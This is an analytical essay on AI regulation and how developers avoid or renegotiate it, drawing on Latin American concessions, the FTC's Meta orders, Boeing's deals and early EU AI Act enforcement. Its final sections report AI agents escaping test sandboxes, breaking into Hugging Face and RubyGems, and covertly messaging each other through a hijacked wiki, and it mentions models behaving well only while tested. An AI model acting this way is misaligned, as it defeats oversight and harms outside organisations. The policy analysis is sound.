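A company can escape a law by not selling where it applies. In 2024 Meta declined to release a model that could interpret images in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, and Apple held back AI features there, citing the Digital Markets Act. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, the head of the trade group CCIA, warned in December 2026 that inconsistent state laws could lead some services to withdraw from American states where compliance is too difficult.

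The size of the market largely determines whether a company would carry out a threat to leave. The hypothetical developer sells €6 billion a year in the EU and wouldn't give that up to avoid a €200 million cost. But suppose an American state accounts for 0.5% of its sales, or €150 million, of which €50 million is profit. If complying with the state's law costs €100 million a year, the company would lose less by leaving. Large markets are still vulnerable to delayed releases, which cost the company far less than withdrawing entirely.

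Withholding a product from a market probably hurts relational enforcement more than rule-based enforcement. An official's influence depends on what the company wants in her territory, so she loses it if the company sells nothing there. The threat to withhold a product also tempts her to bargain, while an official applying a fixed rule has nothing to concede. Going without the product is sometimes acceptable, because people in that market avoid its risks. But they are still exposed to the gravest dangers, since criminals elsewhere could use the model to attack a hospital in a country where it isn't sold.

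### Overriding state laws

A developer facing laws in California, New York and Illinois could escape all of them by securing one federal law that overrides them, which is called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

President Trump then turned to executive power, ordering the attorney general in December 2025 to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. He also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides state laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the agency has the power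 to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Litigation may have led Colorado to replace its 2024 AI Act before any court ruled on it. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC says the new law removes many of the safety and testing requirements. Polis had expressed doubts about the original when he signed it, so he might have wanted changes anyway.

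The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting, which are largely what state frontier AI laws cover. Keith reports that the ban would last three years, which Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, called "a lifetime in AI". In November Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, proposed making the federal law a minimum instead, so that stricter state laws would survive.

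Companies have a reasonable argument for a single national law. Schruers points to state rules that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do so. His association's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is a much weaker argument, because about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the association's economist expects from faster adoption of AI.

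Preemption hurts rule-based enforcement more than relational enforcement because it removes the duties that regulators would enforce. State officials could keep talking to developers, but they would have fewer powers to use if developers didn't listen.

Company leaders have also obtained a softer alternative to legislation. On 29 September 2026 many of them, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, met Trump at the White House. Trump said that he and the companies had signed a voluntary accord and that the companies "have to self-police", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their systems hacking into other systems. Trump also ruled out government limits on AI development that day, although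 Amodei had called that month for leading firms to slow down.

The accord has no official who would treat a company worse for breaking it, so it is closer to self-regulation than to relational enforcement. Trump mentioned the Justice Department and the FBI, which can act when a company breaks a law. The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (2026) notes that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation doesn't show that money bought the accord, since Amodei also attended even though the administration had blacklisted his company.

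### Campaign spending

Companies can also try to influence who writes the rules. In the 2026 elections, Leading the Future, the best-funded AI group favouring light regulation, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Its backers include Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen. Public First, an Anthropic-backed group that favours stricter rules, spent more than $63 million.

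Leading the Future's clearest success was against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law and ran for Congress. The group spent $8 million opposing him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Removing a determined lawmaker for $8 million is a small price for a company that could gain €200 million from skipping one evaluation, and his loss may deter other lawmakers. Bores said the spending drew attention to AI as an issue.

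In November the industry did worse. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, but many of them had safe seats. The group also spent $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost in South Carolina, a strongly Republican state. Public First helped Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law, win seats in the House. Ten of its 17 candidates won.

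White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. This is weak evidence about AI money in particular, because most of the money came from the cryptocurrency industry. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an analysis by The Intercept, reports that AI groups put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. They concentrated on primaries, where fewer people vote and candidates are less well known, and Bores's defeat suggests that this was sensible.

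The group can withstand a few election losses. It intends to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* (2026). This persistence matters because relational enforcement depends on how long a developer expects its relationship with the regulator to last. In the earlier example, good standing was worth €380 million to a developer that expected the relationship to continue indefinitely. If the developer were certain that an election in two years would end the relationship, good standing would be worth only about €128 million, too little to stop it from skipping the evaluation. It would start skipping once it thought the chance of that happening was above about 71%.

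### Trade pressure on Europe

The US government may side with an American company in a dispute with the European Commission. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, €460 million of it for favouring its own services in search and €430 million for stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. The next day Trump said he would open a trade investigation and impose tariffs over the EU's penalties, according to Engadget's *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*.

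In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, this raises *A* at almost no cost to the company. European exporters pay the tariff, rather than the officials who set the fine. These exporters include carmakers that had gained lower American tariffs from a trade deal the year before, and all of them can complain to their own governments about the Commission.

The threats haven't stopped the fines so far. The Commission announced Google's fine on the day the White House introduced new tariffs on 60 trading partners. In mid-October a Washington lobby group was still urging Trump to follow through on his threat, according to RedState's *Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech* (2026). In November the American trade representative proposed tariffs of up to 15% on EU goods, but gave excess manufacturing capacity as the reason, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026).

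In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social media platform X €120 million for breaking the EU's rules on online content. The US State Department then announced sanctions on five people, including a former EU commissioner, and the Justice Department later asked to support X's appeal. X still moved to comply, and in July 2026 the Commission accepted its plan to give researchers more data, subject to an independent audit, according to Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine* (2026).

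Pressure could still have reduced fines or kept the Commission from opening some cases without outsiders knowing. Google's fine was about 0.22% of its annual revenue, against a maximum of 10%, according to The AZB's *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google antitrust fine*, but the Commission may have thought the breach deserved no more.

Trade pressure hurts rule-based enforcement more than relational enforcement, because a fine is public and has a figure that a president can quote. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), a Commission official says the AI Office intends to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Dialogue gives Washington less to attack than a fine does. Researchers and campaign groups have urged the Commission to use its new powers with confidence. One of them, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, expects the first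 three to six months to set the tone for years.

### Making delay and avoidance cost more

Daily penalties take away the profit from continuing a breach. When the Commission fined Google in 2017, it gave the company 90 days to stop or face payments of up to 5% of its parent company's average daily turnover. At the maximum rate, the hypothetical developer would owe about €4.1 million a day, while a breach worth €200 million a year earns it about €0.55 million a day. Google's change to its display in 2017 suggests the threat worked, at least partly. But these penalties could start only after a decision that had taken 79 months, and the AI Act sets no daily rate for model providers.

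EU competition law lets the European Commission impose interim measures, which order a company to stop conduct it suspects is illegal while it investigates, if waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm to competition. The Commission has been reluctant to use them, partly because officials have to justify the order before they have finished collecting evidence. Its 2019 order against the chipmaker Broadcom was the first in 18 years. An interim order would help if an AI developer left out a safeguard, but not if it skipped an evaluation to release a model a few weeks before a rival, because the order could not undo the gain from releasing early. To prevent that, officials have to check the evaluation before release.

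An AI Office order to withdraw a model from the market gives the developer a reason to settle quickly rather than delay, because it loses sales every day the dispute continues. The developer would presumably ask a court to suspend the order, and the threat of withdrawal would be weaker the more often judges agreed. Any rule requiring approval before release would create the same incentive.

Regulators can also charge interest on late fines. If the fine in the earlier example grew by 10% for each year of delay, the chance of punishment needed to deter the developer would stay at 22% however long the case lasted. Interest does not stop a company from continuing to break the rule during the case, though, and a legal maximum could keep the fine from growing enough.

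American states can sue together against companies that can outspend any one opponent. Cigarette makers defeated individual smokers' lawsuits for decades, but in 1998 they agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years. States that sue together can share experts and staff, and the company can't settle separately with the weakest of them for a small sum. A joint case over frontier AI would still need a law with a serious penalty, which SB 53 on its own doesn't provide.

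States have also begun to defend their powers together. In November 2026 the bipartisan National Governors Association asked Congress to let states keep their authority to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. But the governors also said that Washington should handle national and international risks, which could include most of what frontier AI laws are meant to prevent. Trahan's floor would protect stricter state laws on those risks too, if courts could agree on which law is stricter. That may be hard to decide when, for example, a state requires faster incident reports and the federal law requires tougher audits.

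## When the terms are renegotiated

Congress can override a state's law without the state's consent, but more often a regulator and a company keep their arrangement and change its terms, for example by moving a deadline or accepting a promise in place of a penalty. Renegotiation can improve an arrangement that fits badly, but a company that expects it has less reason to comply in the meantime.

### Why terms get reopened

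Nobody can foresee everything that will matter during an agreement. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, add that the parties may be unable to describe future situations precisely enough for a court to check later which one has occurred. The parties therefore leave gaps in the contract and include a way to revise it. For example, a developer and an official may agree that a safety test has become useless because new models recognise it and behave well only while taking it. Neither could have defined that situation two years earlier in words a judge could apply. Replacing the test makes both better off.

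This flexibility weakens deterrence. Suppose the hypothetical developer, which can gain €200 million by skipping an evaluation, sees a 30% chance of paying the AI Act's top fine of €900 million. Its expected penalty is €270 million, so it runs the evaluation. Now suppose it thinks that, if caught, it would have a 40% chance of persuading the regulator to drop the fine in return for a promise to do better. The expected penalty falls to €162 million, so it skips the evaluation. Any chance of such a deal above about 26% would change its decision.

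The regulator may find the deal hard to refuse, because a fine can't undo the breach but a promise might prevent another. Accepting the deal may be a mistake, though, because of what other companies learn from it.

### Concessions in Latin America

The most detailed numbers on renegotiation come from infrastructure. From the mid-1980s, Latin American governments granted private firms concessions, which are contracts to run a road, port or water system and collect what customers pay, usually for 15 to 30 years. Guasch (2004), in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, studied 942 infrastructure contracts in 17 countries. By 2000, firms and governments had renegotiated 30% of them, including 55% of those in transport and 74% of those in water, not counting routine price reviews.

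They also renegotiated quickly, after 2.2 years on average. The firm asked for the change in 61% of cases, the government in 26%, and both in the rest. The changes usually favored firms. Prices rose in 62% of renegotiations and fell in 19%, and firms got more time to make promised investments in 69%.

Some firms had good reasons to renegotiate. Their customers paid in local currency while their loans were often in dollars, so a currency collapse could ruin a sensible plan. But the speed of the changes suggests that many firms had expected to renegotiate when they bid. Suppose an efficient water company needs to charge 10 pesos per cubic metre and bids 10. A less efficient rival needs 11, but bids 9 because it expects to negotiate the price up to 12 once it has the contract. The rival wins, and customers pay 12 instead of 10. An AI developer might accept strict conditions to get a model approved,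 expecting to soften them once businesses depended on it.

| What differed | Share renegotiated | Share renegotiated |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator** | Already in place: 17% | None: 61% |
| **What the firm had to deliver** | Results, such as better service: 18% | Specified investments: 70% |
| **Where the regulatory rules stood** | In a law: 17% | In the contract itself: 40% |
| **How the government chose the winner** | Highest fee paid to the government: 11% | Lowest price for customers: 60% |

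A firm that has paid a large fee loses it by walking away, so its threats to leave are less convincing. But a low renegotiation rate isn't always a good sign. Outside telecommunications, governments and firms renegotiated only 8% of contracts agreed without competitive bidding, compared with 46% of those awarded by auction. According to Guasch, the firms that faced no competing bids had already obtained generous terms and had nothing left to ask for.

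The gap between 17% and 61% probably overstates a regulator's effect. Telecommunications contracts were rarely renegotiated, and if most of them had a regulator, they would account for part of the gap. After allowing for other differences between contracts, Guasch estimated that a regulator reduced the probability of renegotiation by 20 to 40 percentage points.

Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2002), in *Renegotiation of Concession Contracts in Latin America*, explain the effect with a model in which a firm signs before it knows its costs. If they turn out high, it loses money and tries to reopen the contract. With some probability the government can hold it to the terms anyway. In the simplest version,

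chance of renegotiation = (chance of high costs) × (chance that the government gives way)

If costs are high 40% of the time and the government gives way in 30% of those cases, the chance of renegotiation is 12%. A weaker government that gives way 60% of the time faces a 24% chance. A recession raises the chance of high costs, while a regulator makes the government less likely to give way. In one version of the model, a firm that expects to gain from renegotiating spends less beforehand on keeping its costs down, much as the developer skips its evaluation.

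They tested the model on 307 transport and water contracts in five countries. Of these, 162 had changed, 53 of them at the firm's request alone. In the main results, having a regulator in place clearly reduced firms' requests for changes. The effect weakened in several checks that accounted for governments choosing contract terms to suit each project's risks. One possible reason is that regulators help mainly by getting better terms written at the start.

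Governments reopened contracts too, sometimes to win votes. In Pernambuco, Brazil, the regional government cut a road's tolls shortly before an election. Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2006) found in *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* that an experienced regulator mattered most where governance was weak and politicians were likely to take a firm's profits. A regulator with some independence can therefore protect a company as well as its customers, which is a reason for AI developers to want one.

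Renegotiation happens in richer countries too. Risso cites average rates in Portugal of 67% in water and 100% in transport. But a water company has leverage over a government that most AI developers lack, because the city can't do without it. In telecommunications and electricity, where another supplier could often step in, contracts changed much less. A government that relies on several AI developers should find it easier to refuse any one of them.

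### A test for repair and retreat

A regulator that eases a term may be repairing a bad rule or retreating from a good one, and it will usually describe both as repair. Five questions help to tell them apart:

- What new information prompted the change?
- Were the reasons and the new terms public?
- What did the regulator get in return?
- Did the change excuse past breaches?
- Could either side have refused?

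New information is the main justification for reopening the terms. A useful check is whether the regulator would have accepted the new terms at the start, had it known then what it knows now. Making the changes public lets outsiders judge this too, and SB 53 uses the same idea by requiring a large developer to publish its reasons when it materially changes its safety framework. If no other party could have refused the new terms, there was no bargaining. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, for instance, no one outside the company had the power to stop it.

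The answers don't add up to a score. The question about new facts is the easiest to answer with an excuse, because companies can nearly always point to one. Forgiving past breaches does the most damage, because it lowers the penalty every other company expects.

Many of the Latin American changes look like retreats on this test. Prices rose within a few years, after talks that included only the firm and the government, and customers got little in return. Changes that followed a currency collapse look much more like repairs.

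### Facebook's privacy order

In 2012 Facebook accepted an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to settle charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. For 20 years, the company had to get users' clear consent before sharing their information more widely than their settings allowed. It also had to run a privacy programme and have an outside assessor check it every two years.

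In 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. The FTC concluded that Facebook had broken the order, and in July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. It also accepted stricter terms, including a privacy committee on its board and a requirement that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, regularly certify compliance. A federal court approved the settlement in April 2020, according to the FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order*.

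The FTC's settlement with Facebook was mostly a repair. The new information was public, the regulator got money and closer oversight, and either side could have gone to trial instead. But the settlement also released Facebook and its executives from claims that they had breached the 2012 order before June 2019, and two of the five commissioners voted against it. The FTC could release only its own claims, so American states continued to pursue theirs over Cambridge Analytica.

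Facebook, by then renamed Meta, did not want the next change. On 3 May 2023 the FTC proposed to bar the company from making money from minors' data and to restrict its use of facial recognition. It alleged that Meta had not fully complied with the 2020 order and had misled parents about an app for children. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause* relied on a statute that lets the agency alter its own orders when facts or law have changed or the public interest requires it. The commissioners voted 3–0, although Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya questioned whether the ban on using minors' data was closely enough related to the earlier violations, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*.

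Meta denied the allegations and argued that only a court could change the terms. At an FTC hearing (FTC, 2024), its lawyer said the company had consented to later modifications in the 2012 order but not in the 2020 one. Judge Timothy Kelly, who had approved the 2020 settlement, ruled that he had kept no authority over that part of it. In May 2025 an appeals court revived Meta's challenge (MediaPost, *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*). The government replied that Meta had settled knowing that the law allowed the FTC to modify its orders (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt*, 2026). On 12 November 2026 the two sides were still arguing before a judge about who controls the settlement (Mathur-Ashton, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, 2026). The stricter terms haven't taken effect three and a half years after the FTC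 proposed them.

The 2023 proposal is not a retreat, since it would excuse nothing and the FTC published most of its reasons. Whether it counts as repair depends on the disputed facts and on whether Meta can refuse. If the FTC wins, companies will know that the agency can later tighten any settlement under this law, and some that would have settled will go to court instead. If Meta wins, such settlements will be harder to tighten without the company's agreement, and the changes companies agree to mostly favour them.

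American states made faster progress by bringing a new case. They sued Meta in October 2023 over harm to children, five months after the FTC's proposal. On 26 August 2026, a few days into a trial, a judge approved a settlement with 29 of them. According to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026), Meta is expected to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years, plus about $459 million for claims over Cambridge Analytica. It must also limit teenagers' use of its services by default and accept an auditor that it chooses jointly with the states. Hunton's list of duties includes no ban on profiting from minors' data, so on that point the states got less than the FTC wanted, but Meta agreed to the terms because it risked losing at trial.

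### Boeing's three deals

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that pilots knew little about pushed their noses down. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the aviation regulator about the software. On the same day it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and built a programme to prevent fraud. Such an agreement resembles relational enforcement with a formal power in reserve, because prosecutors hold off pursuing the charge for as long as the company complies.

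In January 2024, two days before the three-year term ended, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight. That May the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build and enforce the programme, according to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). Prosecutors could now put the company on trial.

Boeing and the Justice Department negotiated again. In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, objecting to how the government would choose the monitor and to the court's small role. In May 2025, under a new administration, the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement. Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion, including some $455 million for its own safety and compliance work, and the department would drop the charge. Boeing would choose its own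 compliance consultant and would not have an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025).

The department argued that a jury might have let Boeing off without further punishment. The victims' families were divided over the agreement, and prosecutors can bring the charge back if Boeing breaks it. These are reasonable points, but they also explain why the threat of a trial was weak all along. If prosecutors have a 70% chance of winning a $500 million fine, they would rather take a certain $400 million than an average of $350 million. The company would also rather pay $400 million, because a trial that costs it $100 million to fight would bring its average loss to $450 million. Both sides gain from the deal, but a company that foresees it knows that breaking its first agreement will probably lead to a second one.

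On the repair-or-retreat test, the 2025 agreement looks like a retreat. The main changes between the guilty plea and this agreement were that the judge rejected the plea deal and a new administration took office in Washington. Neither was a reason to think Boeing needed less oversight. The department published the terms and got money in return, but it gave up a conviction for the original fraud, even though Boeing had breached the agreement meant to prevent another.

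Boeing and the department were also the only parties that could refuse the deal, and both wanted it. O'Connor wrote that it "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". According to The Texas Lawbook, he dismissed the charge anyway in November 2025 because he read a 1975 precedent as meaning such concerns weren't enough to override the government. The families appealed, and on 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. It also refused to examine the 2021 agreement, reasoning that Boeing's breach had already ended it.

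Courts can refuse some deals. In September 2026 a federal judge declined to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier consent decree between the FTC and TikTok, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026). A consent decree is a court order, whereas the Fifth Circuit treated Boeing's agreements as contracts between the company and prosecutors. An AI regulator that wanted an outside check on its leniency could therefore ask a court to adopt its agreements with developers as orders. The drawback is that a developer can use the court's involvement to resist stricter terms, as Meta did with the FTC.

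The aviation regulator relied much less on courts. After the panel blew out, it limited how many 737 MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month, and it didn't raise the limit until October 2025.

### The EU's AI Omnibus

Lawmakers can renegotiate with a whole industry by amending the law. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people for loans, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, were due a year later. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office began enforcing the duties of general-purpose model providers on schedule.

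The Commission had proposed the change in November 2025. It said that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late and that many governments had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. Without standards, a company would have had to guess what an adequate risk-management system looked like, and an official would have had little to judge it against. The Commission also wanted to cut costs for European firms.

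More than a hundred campaign groups and trade unions attacked the wider package of digital reforms as a historic rollback of rights. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities warned about delaying core protections while the technology was moving so fast, and suggested keeping the original date for some duties. The delay also lets more high-risk systems stay outside the Act even after the duties begin, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly.

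The Commission also lost credibility. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and a spokesman answered that there would be none. Four months later the Commission proposed one. Suppose preparing for a deadline costs a company €10 million, and being unprepared costs it €30 million if the deadline holds but nothing if it moves. The company prepares only if it thinks the deadline has a better than one-in-three chance of holding. Each postponement lowers companies' estimates of that chance. If many of them wait, the industry will be unprepared when the deadline arrives, which becomes an argument for another delay.

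The postponement still does better on the test than Boeing's deal. The missing standards were a real problem, and lawmakers debated it in public. Either the European Parliament or the member states' governments could have rejected the postponement. No company escaped a penalty, because the duties hadn't begun. But the public got little in return. The same package bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. Those bans are worth having, but they don't protect job applicants from being rejected by faulty software next year.

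Fixed dates were a good choice. The Commission had first proposed that the duties begin once standards and other support were ready, with the present dates as the latest start. Industry experts help write those standards, so that version would have given companies a reason to work slowly.

The Latin American evidence suggests that whether the new dates hold will depend on having regulators already at work. Contracts there lasted better where a regulator was in place, and the duties that kept their August 2026 date were those of the AI Office, which had existed since 2024. Europe therefore has until December 2027 to finish the standards and staff its national authorities. The Commission could hardly present a second delay for the same reasons as a response to new information.

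## First experience with the AI laws of the EU and US states

EU lawmakers postponed many of the AI Act's duties in 2026 but kept the original schedule for providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission was preparing its first formal cases within four months of gaining the power to enforce those providers' duties. US states have less enforcement experience so far. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 with no known lawsuit, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

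### Duties and powers under the AI Act

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and for businesses that build on the model. According to the European Commission, it must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also tell the Commission that they are developing such a model, test and secure it, report serious incidents, and reduce the risk of large-scale harms such as chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks and AI acting outside human control.

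The documentation duties are easy to check from outside, because a company has either published a training summary or it hasn't. The safety duties are much broader and require an official to judge whether a developer did enough to keep control of its model, a question on which competent officials could disagree.

All of these duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The AI Office spent that year talking with providers about how they assessed and reduced risks. Mätzler, a lawyer who represented providers in this period, describes its approach as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

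In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office calls these technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and expects to intensify them. When the dialogues aren't sufficient, it may use its formal powers, which range from requests for documents to fines and the withdrawal of a model. This approach resembles the enforcement pyramid, with talks at the base.

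The formal stages of enforcement also allow for talks. As Christoph explains, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it demands access to a model, and again before it requires safety measures. If the provider offers commitments that would address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter.

Suppose a developer's model has broken out of a test. The developer might offer to run all such tests on computers with no internet connection. If the Commission made that promise binding, running a test on a connected computer would be a clear breach, whereas the Act itself contains only a broad duty to reduce risk. The two sides would have written a rule together, using technical knowledge that lawmakers didn't have. The danger is that the developer offers something vague and the Commission accepts it to close the case. Christoph warns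 that other providers would then conclude that vague offers are enough.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice turns the Act's broad duties into more specific steps. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those whose models carry systemic risk.

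According to Soares, the companies that signed the whole Code include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, complaining that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta signed none of it, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties but must show that it meets them in some other way. The AI Office promises lighter scrutiny to companies that do sign, and they also get a regular forum. *EU AI Act*, a guide from the accounting firm BDO, describes a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the Office, that met in January and March 2026 to discuss problems in applying the Code and to comment on draft guidance.

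In return for the prospect of a better relationship with the regulator, signatories accept more precise rules. The Act requires a provider to report a serious incident "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. The Code sets a limit of five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Because the Code is voluntary, a signatory that misses the five-day limit hasn't automatically broken the Act, but it has lost its easiest way of showing that it complied.

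### The incidents of summer 2026

The first test of these laws came from security failures at the developers. In May 2026 some OpenAI systems got into RubyGems, a site that distributes software written in the programming language Ruby. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* reports that RubyGems closed new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that a testing contractor had misconfigured the environment, giving Claude a real internet connection in what should have been a simulation.

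The Indian Express reported that Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had told the Commission about the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic about its three cases, before telling the public. The officials also said they would see whether they needed to follow up formally. The Commission's powers to fine began two days later.

The theory of relational enforcement would predict those calls, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Other organisations had been attacked, so both companies had reason to expect the news to come out anyway. Incidents that no outsider has noticed are a better test of candour, and OpenAI's record on those is worse.

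In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Reuters found that the company's leaders knew weeks before they said anything. OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission, but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier wouldn't say when. He said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about remedies.

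OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv in September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*), adding that the Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI has an arguable defence, since it says its systems used RubyGems only to reach the internet for harmless tasks, and the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. But after the cooperative year, one might have expected OpenAI to file a report even if it was unsure whether it had to.

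The Office's officials were talking to both companies, but this was hard to see from outside. At the end of July the Digital SME Alliance, a European association of small technology companies, complained that Europe had met the Hugging Face breach with silence. The officials may have been right to talk quietly, but nobody else could tell whether they were pressing the companies or reassuring them.

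### From talks to formal requests

Accounts differ on when the Office first used its new powers. Mondaq gives 29 August, while Mätzler, who represents providers, gives 24 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the information requests had gone out. The later date may come from Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, who wrote about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September.

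One set of the August requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing, and how developers monitor models after release. The other covered training data and copyright. The Commission named no recipients. Regnier declined to tell reporters whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. He called the letters simple requests for information and said that dialogue was continuing with all the companies.

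Mätzler says the August letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests. In EU competition cases, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer, but it must answer a request made by formal decision. Mondaq describes the same distinction for AI systems that the Office supervises, but treats requests to providers of general-purpose models as binding. A company could perhaps have disputed whether it had to reply to the August letters, but none is known to have done so.

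In October the Commission turned to the incidents themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 9 October Virkkunen told the Act's Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the Office, that its requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. KultureGeek reports that the Commission also wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected any European companies, and how the two developers have changed their risk assessments since. It is the only outlet to say that each company has had two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November.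 Two requests each would fit a general letter in August and a specific one in October.

Most recently, on 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission itself said only that it was assessing the replies.

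The Office moved from phone calls in July to voluntary documents, formal requests and probably a formal case in about five months. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors took longer than that to draft an agreement they never delivered. The Office's actions were consistent with its stated policy of starting with dialogue and escalating when that doesn't produce enough. Outsiders can't judge whether the voluntary documents were poor because the companies were hiding something or because the Office wanted details that no one had thought to record.

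### Whether the Act covers a model under test

A formal case would have to establish that the Act applies. The Act covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", according to the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). It also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released. Some lawyers conclude that, if so, the Act didn't apply to it.

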